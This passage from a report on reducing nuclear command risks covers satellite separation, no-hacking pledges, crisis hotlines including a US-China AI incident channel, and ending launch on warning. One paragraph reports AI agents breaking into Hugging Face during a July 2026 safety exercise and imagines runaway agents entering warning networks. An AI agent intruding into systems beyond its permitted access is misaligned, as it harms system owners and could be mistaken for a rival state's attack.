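Separating nuclear from conventional systems may also show an enemy planning a first strike which satellites to hit. But it would help an enemy who wants to keep a war conventional avoid those satellites, and entanglement is most dangerous in that case. The objection is therefore more a reason to give dedicated systems good backups than to keep sharing. Trust is a harder problem, because a rival can watch a satellite but cannot read its encrypted traffic. A country might therefore call its most valuable conventional systems "nuclear" to protect them.

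Nuclear and conventional early warning are especially difficult to separate. An infrared satellite detects a missile's heat whatever warhead it carries, so a country that wanted separate systems would have to build two that detect the same launches and forbid its conventional forces to use one of them.

### Pledges not to break in

Two governments could promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. If they kept the promise, neither could secretly disable the other's weapons, and neither would mistake the other's spying software for sabotage. A ban on sabotage alone would not prevent that mistake, because the victim often cannot tell spying software from software meant for sabotage.

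Researchers have proposed such pledges for more than a decade, but no two nuclear rivals are publicly known to have made one. In a related agreement, India and Pakistan pledged in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite several military crises. The agreement covers reactors and similar plants, but not command networks.

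Listing networks would be much riskier than listing reactors, which are easy to see anyway. Under the pledge, each side would also give up a way to watch for launch preparations, and perhaps to disable the other's missiles in a war. Officials who want to stop North Korean missiles before launch would probably oppose any pledge that covered North Korea.

The usual objection to an agreement not to hack nuclear systems is that it would be hard to verify. No inspector can search every computer a country might use for hacking, and the victim would have to find the intrusion and work out who was responsible. But cheating on a large scale would be risky. Suppose a victim has a 20% chance of finding any given intrusion each year. A state that kept up one intrusion for a year would have an 80% chance of escaping notice, but if it kept up five for three years, the victim would have about a 96% chance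 of finding at least one.

A state might also keep the pledge out of self-interest, because an intrusion that its rival discovers in a crisis could start the escalation that both want to avoid. In the wargame with 580 players, only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, which is another reason for restraint. A government can restrain itself without an agreement, for example by requiring its leader's approval before anyone enters a nuclear network. The case for restraint is weakest against a country with few weapons and poor defences, because an exploit seems most likely to work there.

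### Crisis channels

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The promise to report interference applies well to cyber intrusions, although the negotiators almost certainly weren't thinking of them.

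A call to the other side cannot show that a missile warning is false if it produces only a denial, since an attacker would also deny having launched. The call helps more if the other side supplies something to check, such as the launch site and time of a research rocket. A president with 18 minutes to decide could try calling, but one with three minutes probably would not have time.

The newest channel is for reporting incidents that involve AI, which the United States and China announced in September 2026 along with regular talks on AI. The two countries' texts match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Alarm in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted discussions of such a channel that spring, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

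By November the US and China were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Bessent said that the new dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not make clear who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

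In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the channel would need each government to first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says in the same article that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

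The channel could matter for nuclear command because an intruder may now be software that no government sent. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If agents like these got into a warning network, the victim might well blame a rival government. The channel would let that government explain what had happened and hand over technical records as evidence. Without such records, the victim would have little reason to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could also blame a runaway agent.

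The equipment for a channel is cheap, but a government that uses it to report an incident may reveal a weakness or a secret project. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Each side can check that the other answers but can't confirm that it reports everything.

### Giving leaders more time

A government that ends launch on warning decides in advance not to fire until a nuclear weapon has exploded. A false alarm could still frighten its leaders and put bombers on alert, but it could not cause a launch before everyone learned that no missile was coming. The policy works equally well against false alarms caused by a hacker, a faulty chip or a mistaken AI model, so nobody has to predict which will cause the next one. It removes the deadline from the decision-time sum rather than trying to save a minute or two before it.

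The price is that a real attack might destroy the land-based missiles. For the United States this would leave a large force. If eight submarines were at sea, each with 20 missiles carrying four warheads, 640 warheads would survive even if every silo and bomber base were lost. (These are round numbers, not official ones.)

Critics reply that the promise would invite a first strike. An enemy who knew that the United States would wait could plan to destroy its silos, its command posts and perhaps its president. The surviving submarines are a strong answer to this, but only if they stay hidden and someone can still send them orders. Better AI for finding submarines or a cyberattack on the transmitters would weaken that answer. A country without secure submarines, or with nobody ready to take over from a dead leader, has much more reason not to make the promise.

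The main benefit of a promise not to launch under attack is that the country's own leaders no longer have to decide within minutes. Other countries could not verify the promise, because it concerns secret plans and the missiles would remain ready, but the leaders gain this time whether or not a rival believes them. A rival that doubts the promise is also less tempted to strike first than one that believes it. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, but he kept the option.

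Lowering alert levels goes further, by making a quick launch physically impossible. Crews might remove warheads or other parts from the missiles, so that getting them ready would take hours or days. Blair, the former launch officer, was a prominent supporter of this measure. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union took their bombers and hundreds of missiles off alert, which shows that rivals can do this when relations are improving. Washington and Moscow pledged in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other, but this achieved much less, because crews could restore the targets within minutes and nobody could check whether the pledge was being kept.

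The main objection to removing warheads from missiles is that it could lead to a race to re-alert in a crisis. One side might start to put its warheads back, and the other, seeing or merely suspecting this, would hurry to do the same. Whichever side finished first might be tempted to strike.

The danger of a race to make nuclear missiles ready depends on how the weapons are stored. Suppose two countries each have 400 missiles without warheads and can make ten ready per hour, and one starts five hours before the other notices. By then it has 50 ready missiles and its rival has none. If the rival keeps all its warheads in ten depots, 50 missiles would probably be enough to destroy them. If it keeps each warhead beside its own silo, 50 missiles with one warhead each could destroy at most an eighth of them. Inspectors or cameras at the silos could shorten the five hours, but both countries would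 have to allow them. Submarines that remained ready at sea would reduce the advantage of winning the race, but would also leave some weapons that a leader could launch quickly.

A government could avoid the race by ending launch on warning but keeping its missiles on alert. But a frightened president could still break the rule and order a launch within minutes.
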